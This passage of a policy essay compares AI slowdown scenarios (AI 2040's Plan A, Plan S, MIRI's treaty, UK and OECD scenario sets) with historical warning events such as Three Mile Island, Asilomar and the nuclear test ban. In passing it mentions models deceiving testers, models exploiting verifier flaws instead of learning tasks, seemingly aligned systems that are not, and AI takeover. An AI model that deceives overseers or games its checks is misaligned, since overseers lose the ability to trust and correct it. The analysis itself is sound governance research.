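The host countries may be the weak point. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the money is good enough.

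Destroying chips also leaves the knowledge intact, so anyone who started racing again could use the methods published during the slowdown. The Consortium tries to limit this by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, because governments can't withdraw an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. How far regulators could hold back better algorithms while publishing all the research is one of the less certain parts of the plan.

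Plan A assumes that any agreement will eventually break down. Alexander points to New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that was suspended in 2023 and lapsed in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also improve, so one day a university's computers may be enough to train a dangerous model, and neither government could then be sure that the other wasn't training one. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

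### Political will and the missing takeover

Some readers who otherwise admire the work doubt the American side of the deal. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, argues that it requires political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view by 2028, including the idea that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. The commenter writes that most politicians see these as separate issues. A president who worried about job losses and disliked AI companies might regulate AI on both grounds without negotiating with China.

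The same reader asks why the American government doesn't take over the companies. The reader argues that it has legal tools such as the Defense Production Act, and that in an election dominated by AI the candidate with the simplest remedy might win. The reader also doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, with or without a deal. *AI 2040* includes a takeover of sorts in Plan B, alongside sabotage, but none of its five plans combines nationalisation with a treaty.

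The principles behind *AI 2040* suggest why it would not recommend that combination. Plan A lets many companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, and Kokotajlo considers it terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the most powerful systems. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a reply on behalf of the team says the team worked hard to reduce this risk. That is a reason to avoid nationalisation, but it doesn't show that nationalisation is unlikely. Nationalisation could also change the negotiations, because China would then be dealing with a government that owned the American frontier outright and had more to lose from a tie.

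Others object to the inspections themselves. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog finds the prospect of the American and Chinese governments monitoring all compute at least as frightening as superintelligence. Alexander rejects such comparisons in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The thresholds support him at first, since 2,800 H100-equivalents cost about $18 million, far more than a home computer costs or a small business could afford. His answer is weaker later on, given his own worry about university computers. He concedes that completely stopping hardware progress could require measures that look authoritarian, which is another reason for the deal to achieve its aims quickly.

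The deepest disagreement is about the premise. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, says he struggles to engage with the scenario because he doesn't share the intuition that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that people who don't should oppose Plan A and say so. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the advice and finds it close to what fairly competent governments would do. Greenblatt thinks that even a partial or poorly executed version would help. If he is right, a government that managed only inspections and public research would still gain something, and the president's choice would be less all-or-nothing than the five plans suggest.

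### Why not shut everything down?

A government that can carry out Plan A has already persuaded its rival to pause training and admit inspectors, so it might be able to go further and choose Plan S. In that branch, a new president declares that nobody should build superintelligence, and China agrees. Existing models keep running, but governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms.

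AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might turn out better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done. It also raises the risk of covert projects. A hidden project using smuggled chips would stay far behind legal projects that keep improving, but it could become the most advanced in the world if everyone else had stopped.

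Under Plan A, AI systems would do most of the safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times faster than people, could do it in a few years. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, doubts this step. He expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and ignore an honest warning to stop. He still calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. For Soares, the decision in 2029 would matter less than a later one, made when the research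 went badly.

MIRI's own proposals also leave the choice at the fork to governments. In 2025 its researchers described four ways in which states might respond to advanced AI. They favoured building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders, and later using it for a coordinated halt. They set no date for the halt, but the Off Switch has to be built first. One of the alternatives is an American national project that races for unilateral control.

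MIRI has since drafted the full text of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. MIRI accepts that the treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but thinks a race would be worse on balance. It is more open about what the United States would lose than the story of a wise president is, although the two proposals require much the same concession.

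*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, asks countries to act immediately by passing laws that would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to stop rivalry between states or rogue development from undermining the ban. The ban would last roughly twice as long as the delay in Plan A, so it depends even more heavily on a lasting agreement. A reader who leans towards Plan S recommends *A Narrow Path* in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

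Which plan looks best therefore depends on how long a US–China deal would hold and how hard alignment is. Plan A risks handing power to untrustworthy systems if alignment takes 30 years, but if deals tend to fail after 10 years, Plan S risks restarting the race with little gained from the delay.

### Slowing down at home first

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, says it may be better to regulate American companies first and then extend the rules abroad. Kokotajlo took the same view in the July interview. In *AI 2040*, the agreement with China comes before any serious regulation at home. The team worked out its proposals in less than a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international effort to pace AI development, and it describes them as tentative. The post presents four options.

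1. Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Companies spend at least 70%, say, of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they must publish.
3. Companies may use AI in their research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
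4. Companies stay below a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors estimate.

The team would start with the pause as a stopgap, move on to either the second or the third option, and aim for the fourth. Publication makes the second option easier to enforce. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company that has to publish its results gains little from passing off capabilities work as safety research, because its competitors also benefit.

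These rules don't require another country's agreement, although some may need approval from Congress. They would also slow China, whose companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms discovered in the United States. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A domestic slowdown could therefore last a year or so, and the United States could speed up again if China came too close. An international agreement could allow a slowdown of years or even decades.

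The team illustrates the difference with an example in which assessors estimate that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that domestic limits could lower it to about 40% without letting China get ahead. That would be a large improvement, but it would still leave an enormous risk.

If the United States slowed down first, that could also help later negotiations. China might follow its example, and regulators would learn how to run inspections before a treaty depended on them. But in *AI 2040*, China signs partly because it is losing and would welcome a tie. If the United States slows down without asking for anything in return, China gets some of that benefit before talks begin. The United States would then need a credible threat to speed up again to get China to negotiate.

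The team agrees that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members would impose the limits today, while others expect little benefit from starting so soon. All members favour moderate trials now so that officials can learn to enforce the rules. Waiting for the milestone is risky because people may argue over whether AI has reached it, and AI may pass a more dangerous one before they agree.

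## Warning events: how they work as triggers, and what earlier technologies show

Many scenarios avoid a dispute over milestones by having a warning event force the decision. A warning event is an incident or finding that shows a danger before the worst harm has happened. Examples are the leaked memo in *AI 2027* and the public alarms in *AI 2040*. Such an event may never occur. If it does, it will slow development only if people blame AI for it, somebody has a proposal ready, and a person with enough authority adopts that proposal before attention fades. Even then, the result may be a faster race.

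### Getting noticed and getting blamed

To work as a trigger, a warning event has to be big enough to notice but leave someone able to respond. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the pseudonymous writer lc expects that a COVID-scale disaster would bring AI research close to a shutdown if the public could clearly blame it on a large technology company. But lc doubts that such a disaster will happen, because a misaligned system with that much influence could probably kill everyone instead.

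Smaller events are easier to dismiss. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern on the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern argues that people infer, rather than observe, that an event is a warning shot. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so some people see a warning where others see a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

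Experts may disagree about the cause of even a large disaster. A commenter on lc's post imagines a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Some experts blame an AI that broke into the control systems, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or bad security. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but some experts still disagree, the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI was responsible.

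According to lc, attribution matters because people respond differently to accidents than to natural events. A pandemic looks like a natural misfortune made worse by dull institutional failures, whereas an industrial accident gives the public, the press and politicians someone to blame. On this view, American laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, escaped restrictions after COVID because the virus did not come from them. The main evidence lc offers for the power of blame is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is a less helpful example than it looks.

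### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument that people will not agree on the danger in time. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, is close. Much of its reasoning also applies to accidents, which it doesn't discuss.

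Eliezer Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so they all see calm faces. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

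Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there will be warning signs of advanced AI, but that people will always be able to dispute them: "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could win at chess without general intelligence. People can dismiss the next milestone in the same way. Experts can't settle the argument either, because a technology feels decades away until someone works out how to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he supervised the first one in 1942.

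Yudkowsky adds what he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country so careless that it protects every bank account with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. He argues that it will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, because a country that could respond well to the theft would probably have fixed the problem earlier. This is a bigger problem for a scenario with a fork than the claim about smoke is, because it implies that a government that has ignored the danger so far would handle even an undisputed warning badly.

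One of Yudkowsky's predictions has been partly tested. He wrote that some leading scientists would accept AGI as imminent only when AI seemed smart in conversation, and that by then it would already be AGI. A later commenter on the essay says that ChatGPT does seem smart in conversation, and asks whether it therefore counts as AGI. The sign arrived, and people still disagreed about what it meant. This supports Yudkowsky's view that signs stay open to dispute, but not his assumption that this one would come too late to be useful.

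Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes Yudkowsky's account of the psychology. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She argues that alarms rarely create the common knowledge Yudkowsky describes, and that people usually escape danger without it. In her account, evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people speak up early and bear the embarrassment. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace admits it is not obvious that the process can meet the challenge of AI.

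Recent experience favours Grace on this point, since the AI company employees who called for pacing development in 2026 did so without any single sign that settled the argument. But her account is also a problem for a scenario that depends on one warning. If agreement builds up over many events, as she argues, the last event before the decision may have contributed little to it, and if Yudkowsky is right, no event will produce the agreement the scenario requires.

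### Why some disasters produce laws

Political scientists have studied the later steps, from attention to action, for decades. John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government agenda, summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), separates three streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains the solutions people are promoting, and the politics stream covers which parties hold power, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood. When the streams come together, advocates have a window to get their proposal onto the agenda. A focusing event, such as a disaster, pushes only the problem stream, so it can fail to bring about action if no solution is ready or the politics are unfavourable.

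Thomas Birkland turned Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event into one that researchers can measure. He defines it as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or suggests future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

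Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The damage was highly visible, and legislators already had bills they could pass. Birkland concludes that Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics were already highly polarised. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but don't often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland likewise found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after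 an event.

A finding that a model deceives its testers resembles Three Mile Island, because the harm is intangible and both developers and critics already have opinions about it. A crash or blackout that killed people would be closer to the Exxon Valdez spill, where the oil slick was hard to deny, but only if investigators could trace the accident to an AI.

The lack of a prepared proposal is a separate weakness. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost no one is working on how to prepare for one, particularly an ambiguous one. MIRI's draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's plans have since filled part of that gap by providing written proposals. But the policy window usually lasts only while the press and public are focused on the disaster and the recovery. Given Alexander's estimate of the preparation time, the monitoring technology for a US–China deal would probably not be ready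 in time unless work on it had begun before the event.

Even a law passed in time may not change much. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many laws enacted after disasters only put more money into existing programmes. They also cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that change comes from accumulated experience. This is another reason to suspect that a scenario with one decisive accident has compressed a longer process.

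### What COVID says about governments

The main argument from experience against counting on warning events is that the world recently had a very large one, the COVID-19 pandemic, and wasted it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) says that in early 2021 he urged members of the effective altruism movement to get governments to handle biological risk sensibly, as a practice run for AI. He expected that if countries couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, they wouldn't coordinate on AI. By October 2022 he judged that advocates had achieved almost nothing, and the US government was still funding research he considered dangerous.

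Soares finds the comparison so discouraging because biology should have been the easier case. Governments fund much of the risky research themselves, and he says it has little support beyond a handful of scientists who find it interesting. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He has some sympathy for the hope that advocates will do better once they hold more senior positions, but he says anyone who relies on it should explain why reasonable advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

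Several replies question how much one example can show. One commenter lists threats that governments took seriously, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K bug, unsecured Soviet weapons and asteroids, and notes that governments acted on some of them before a disaster. The commenter suggests that the response depends on whether the danger could affect decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives, whether there is a good political story and what options already exist. A defender of Soares answers that controlling AGI would be harder than handling any of these threats, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has.

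Others dispute the record. A participant in British policy work found policy easy to influence and came away hopeful. An American describes how President Biden's Build Back Better bill gained and then lost $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, because the lobby behind the money could get it onto the agenda but couldn't defend it against rival interests. Better lobbying might have prevented that failure, which had little to do with disbelief in pandemics. This explanation is more hopeful than the law of continued failure.

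DeLeo and colleagues suggest another reading, that COVID was never a typical focusing event. It was harmful and relatively rare, but to American policymakers it was not sudden. It spread across the world instead of striking one place, and officials knew about it before the public did. It did draw attention. In their statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in COVID cases went with a rise of more than 300% in *New York Times* stories about new diseases. Congress passed eleven laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, but all dealt with the pandemic's effects and none was meant to prevent the next one. The study ends too early to show whether Congress later turned to prevention, though Soares's complaint two years on suggests it did little.

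COVID is therefore a poor guide to how governments would respond to a sudden accident that everyone blames on one company. It is more useful for predicting how they would respond to troubling results that accumulate slowly and that insiders see first, as happens in several AI scenarios. Soares's pessimism seems justified in those scenarios.

### When a warning speeds up the race

A warning event can be widely accepted and prompt quick action, yet speed up a race instead of slowing it. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had known about Soviet science without worrying much, but Sputnik made its significance clear to them. The launch was public and undisputed, and policymakers responded quickly by racing harder. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, the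 US government's main funder of basic research, was three times its level before the launch.

An AI incident could do the same, because evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, a health minister sees a reason to restrict it, while a defence minister may see a weapon that a rival will soon have. Which minister decides could then matter more than how clear the evidence is. One commenter on lc's post finds it entirely plausible that a warning would, on balance, bring AGI closer, and just as plausible that a warning would delay it.

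Restrictions can also go wrong. Another commenter warns that Congress would ban whatever made sense to it, and might accidentally outlaw some of the most promising approaches to safety. A third expects a disaster to stop the most advanced projects but not the field, which would resume in other countries or in secret. lc partly agrees and predicts a response like the one to September 11, with useful new institutions and a war in the wrong country. Such a response might count as a slowdown, but whether it made anyone safer would depend on which work stopped and who continued.

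### Recombinant DNA: a pause without an accident

In the 1970s, molecular biologists paused some of their own research before it had harmed anyone. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 the technique had become much easier. Scientists at a conference that June voted to raise the matter with the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

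In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and other journals asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

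The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 scientists argued for more than three days and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. For example, they could use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into binding rules for the researchers it funded, and from the end of the decade it relaxed the rules as experience accumulated and no harm appeared.

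The letter now looks more decisive than the Asilomar conference. It named the experiments, asked for a halt and described the process that would end it. The people who identified the problem also wrote the proposal and had to comply with it, so nobody needed to persuade a reluctant government before attention faded. The experiments had already stopped seven months before Asilomar, which set the terms on which they restarted. The conference would have seemed like the fork at the time, because the scientists were divided and the talks could have failed, and many people still remember it that way.

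The halt was also easier because few of the scientists who paused in 1974 had investors to answer to. They gave up time and perhaps priority in publication, but Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The NIH could also enforce the later rules by withholding grants. Neither condition holds for AI companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The case is therefore encouraging evidence that warnings can work without an accident, but much weaker evidence that voluntary restraint can work under commercial pressure.

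### Reactor orders: a slowdown before the accident

On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. lc argues that the accident let anti-nuclear activists win regulations so strict that new plants could no longer pay for themselves. But the number of reactors that American utilities ordered each year does not fit this account of a warning leading to a slowdown.

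| Year | New reactor orders in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 |
| 1973 | 41 |
| 1974 | 28 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |
| 1979 | 0 |

Published lists of reactor orders differ by one or two in some years, but all show the same pattern. Orders fell by about nine-tenths between 1973 and 1975, four years before the accident, so the accident can't have caused the drop. Utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities found that they had ordered plants they wouldn't need, while high interest rates, long delays and rising construction costs made each plant more expensive. Regulation contributed to the costs, so activists may have had some influence before 1979.

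Many separate decisions by utility companies in 1974 and 1975 now look decisive in the slowdown of nuclear power. No one decided to slow the industry as a whole, and a single vote could not have reversed the slowdown. An observer in 1979 would have called the Three Mile Island accident the fork, and lc's account shows how persuasive that view remains.

The Three Mile Island accident is best understood as helping to make an existing slowdown in nuclear power permanent. Reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Afterwards, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and new safety requirements raised the cost of plants under construction. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades, and without the accident they might have started again once demand recovered. But companies kept finishing plants they had already begun, and the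 number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990. The date of the slowdown therefore depends on whether it is measured by orders or by operating reactors.

### Nuclear tests: stopped, resumed and then limited

Nuclear testing had a dramatic warning event in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat. The crew became ill, and one died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. Public fear of fallout grew as scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth.

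The halt took more than four years to arrive. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened treaty talks at the end of October, and all three had stopped testing by early November. Each had promised to stop, but they had signed no agreement. The three kept their promises for almost three years, although France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in 1960.

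On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history. The nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. By then, anyone who had seen the promises of 1958 as the fork would have concluded that the slowdown had failed.

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis frightened both leaders and made an agreement more attractive, so it is a plausible trigger for the treaty. But it had nothing to do with testing, and the idea of a partial ban was older. President Eisenhower had suggested banning only atmospheric tests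 in 1959, and the United States and Britain had submitted a similar draft treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The Soviets had turned down both.

The main obstacle was inspection. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets would allow three. The governments avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each could detect the other kinds from outside. An observer in 1958 would have picked the moratorium as the fork, and one in late 1962 would probably have picked the Cuban missile crisis. The decision to leave out underground tests looks more important now, although it might not have come without the crisis. Historians also point to the Soviet quarrel with China, which gave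 Nikita Khrushchev another reason to improve relations with the West.

The same decision limited what the treaty achieved. The treaty succeeded in greatly reducing fallout, the subject of the 1954 warning, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A warning about one harm can easily lead to a remedy for that harm alone, as would happen if an AI accident led only to better security for hospital software.

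### How far the three cases can be trusted

These cases are evidence against treating an accident as the normal trigger of a slowdown. Biologists paused without one, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the nuclear industry had its accident. The test ban followed a frightening crisis, but the proposal for it was already several years old. The cases fit better with Kingdon's account, in which an event helps only if a workable solution is already available and the politics allow it. They also give some support to Grace, because concern built up over years in the two deliberate slowdowns.

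They are much weaker evidence about how often warnings work. All three ended in some kind of slowdown and became famous partly for that reason, so they leave out warnings that people forgot and those, like Sputnik, that led to a faster race. A fair estimate would need a list of warnings compiled without regard to what followed. Birkland's comparison of four types of disaster comes closer, but it covers domestic American politics. Apart from nuclear power, the hazards it compares also don't involve rivals racing to build the thing that causes the harm.

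Hindsight also affects which events seem decisive. Records show that reactor orders had collapsed by 1979, but the claims about Berg's letter and the decision to leave out underground tests depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. If Asilomar had ended in a quarrel, the pause might have fallen apart and the letter would now look unimportant. Yudkowsky warns that signs look clear in history books because historians already know which ones mattered. Forks look clear for the same reason, even in scenarios about the future, where the writer decides which event will matter and then has the characters recognise it.

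## Scenario sets without a fork: starting conditions and gradual drift

Some scenario sets have no decisive event or choice. In these sets, racing or slowing is either a starting condition or the result of many small steps, none of which decides the outcome on its own.

### From 25 uncertainties to five worlds

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (July 2025) describes five worlds called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off. The researchers built them by morphological analysis, which lists every combination of the main uncertainties' possible values and removes the ones that don't make sense.

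The nine yes-or-no statements behind the Centre's 512 combinations came from a list of 25. The researchers kept those in the middle of the causal chain and set aside earlier causes and later consequences. They then checked pairs and triplets of values for consistency. For instance, they ruled out a US–China arms race in any world where AI cannot greatly speed up AI research, because they thought governments would not treat AI as a national security priority in that case. This removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The judgement is debatable, because the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons even though those weapons did nothing to speed up their own development.

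Four of the nine statements concern racing or cooperation. One is true if the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage. Another is true if a binding multilateral agreement restricts powerful models. The other two are about whether the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one and whether there is a clear front-runner. All four describe an existing situation and do not cover who moved first or who turned down an offer.

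The selection also removed most of the events that might prompt someone to act. The Centre for Future Generations classes public backlash, a global recession and a company's breach of its own safety threshold as upstream causes, so it leaves them out of the grid. Such causes can appear only in a scenario's narrative. The Diplomacy scenario, for example, starts from the assumption that a widely publicised AI incident leads to international cooperation. The history of warning events suggests that the step from incident to cooperation is the one most likely to fail.

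### When the worlds part

All five scenarios begin in mid-2025. Arms race diverges from the other four almost at once, because American officials and executives already describe AI as a contest to win at all costs. Plateau diverges from the remaining three by late 2025, when funding for very large data centres becomes harder to find. Big AI, Diplomacy and Take-off diverge from one another by early 2026. Export controls on chips hold Chinese developers back in Big AI, but those developers stay competitive in the other two. In Take-off, companies shift computing power from customers to their own research, while in Diplomacy they keep their strongest systems in-house because they aren't comfortable selling them.

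Every pair of worlds has therefore diverged within about eight months of publication, leaving readers little time to influence which one they would live in. The technology diverges later than the politics. In the Centre's projections of how far AI automates AI research, Arms race follows the same path as Diplomacy until 2027. For about two years, the two worlds have opposite politics but much the same AI technology. The scenario set assumes this political difference, whereas a writer of forked scenarios would have looked for a decision that caused it.

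Each world later splits into two endings, which look like forks until one asks what separates them.

| World | When the endings part | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | mid-2027 | Whether one enormous training run works |
| Big AI | early 2027 | How far an American rule on open models reaches, and whether Europe can build a rival |
| Diplomacy | early 2029 | Whether safety research keeps up with AI's abilities |
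| Arms race | mid-2028 | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | early 2030 | Whether AI systems that seemed aligned really were |

Only Big AI and Arms race split over something a government does, and neither split is over whether to slow down. Arms race does include that choice. In July 2028 China's president publicly offers a pause in military AI development, linked to China's conduct towards Taiwan, and the United States refuses because nobody could verify the pause. It refuses in both endings, so the scenario never shows what would have happened if it had accepted. In the blockade ending, the two countries pause some military programmes, but only after a nuclear standoff.

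### Six scales and four speeds

The UK government built its original 2023 scenarios from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties and plots the scores on a radar chart.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
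|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means AI systems mostly do what their operators intend. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026.

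The narratives mostly describe 2030, and the first dated differences between them come in 2028. After 2028, progress slows in Slow Burn because developers run short of compute and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs. It slows in Open Frontier because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, companies begin replacing office workers on a large scale in 2029, while in Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks.

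The table has no world in which governments slow progress on purpose. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, although cooperation is highest in one and lowest in the other. Cooperation in this set produces shared safety standards but has no visible effect on pace. The five worlds do not test whether diplomacy can slow AI down, though an official who knew only these worlds might conclude that it cannot.

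*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four scenarios that differ only by the pace of AI progress: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. A column in The Northlines describes Progress Stalls as a world where the most advanced systems stop improving but businesses keep finding uses for existing ones. In that scenario, AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it still needs a lot of human help.

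The three sets resemble one another partly because they share advisers. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD report's first author, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and reviewed the British ones. The absence of a fork in all three sets is therefore weak evidence that the future has none.

### A slowdown nobody chooses

Plateau gives the most detailed account of how progress could slow without anyone intending it. In 2025 developers release models that are good at mathematics and code, and specialised agents find paying users. But agents meant to handle any computer task lose track of what they are doing and cost a lot to run. Companies take years to adopt AI because they have to customise it, check its security and train staff. Developers are also running out of good text to train on. Rumours about this spread just as a trade war makes American data centres more expensive and a recession looms,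 so investors become reluctant to fund the largest sites.

Training doesn't slow immediately. In mid-2026 training the largest models still takes well over 10^27 operations, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4, because the money for the data centres was committed before the downturn. Developers use much of this compute for training by trial and error, in which software called a verifier marks each attempt. Every subject needs its own verifier, and models often learn to exploit its flaws instead of mastering the task. By late 2026 companies have neither the data nor the money to train much larger models, and turn to cheaper ones that run on phones and laptops.

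In Plateau, the technology disappoints, and officials no longer expect AI to give either the United States or China a decisive military advantage. The race between the two countries fades, and research slows without an agreement. In *AI 2040*, the two governments have to reach an agreement before research can slow.

The leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt in 2027 with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the gains are modest, the company's chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter" (a collapse in interest and funding), and AI shares plunge.

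Investors, customers and managers have each decided what to do with their own money, and together they have slowed the whole field. One more confident investor would have changed little, just as one more reactor order in 1975 would not have revived the American nuclear industry. But because nobody agreed to slow down, nothing stops the race from resuming. In the other ending, FrontierAI's training run works, a leading chipmaker's shares jump by 20% and a competitor matches the result within four months.

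An unplanned slowdown may also do less for safety than its length suggests. In both of the slow British scenarios, society has more time to adapt, but the investment cuts extend to safety research, leaving less money for work on alignment.

Plateau's dates have already proved wrong. The UK government reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% in 2025. Investors could still lose interest later, as they do in 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Larger investments might make the fall in funding steeper, but more data centres would already be paid for when it came.

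### Drift through rules and through concessions

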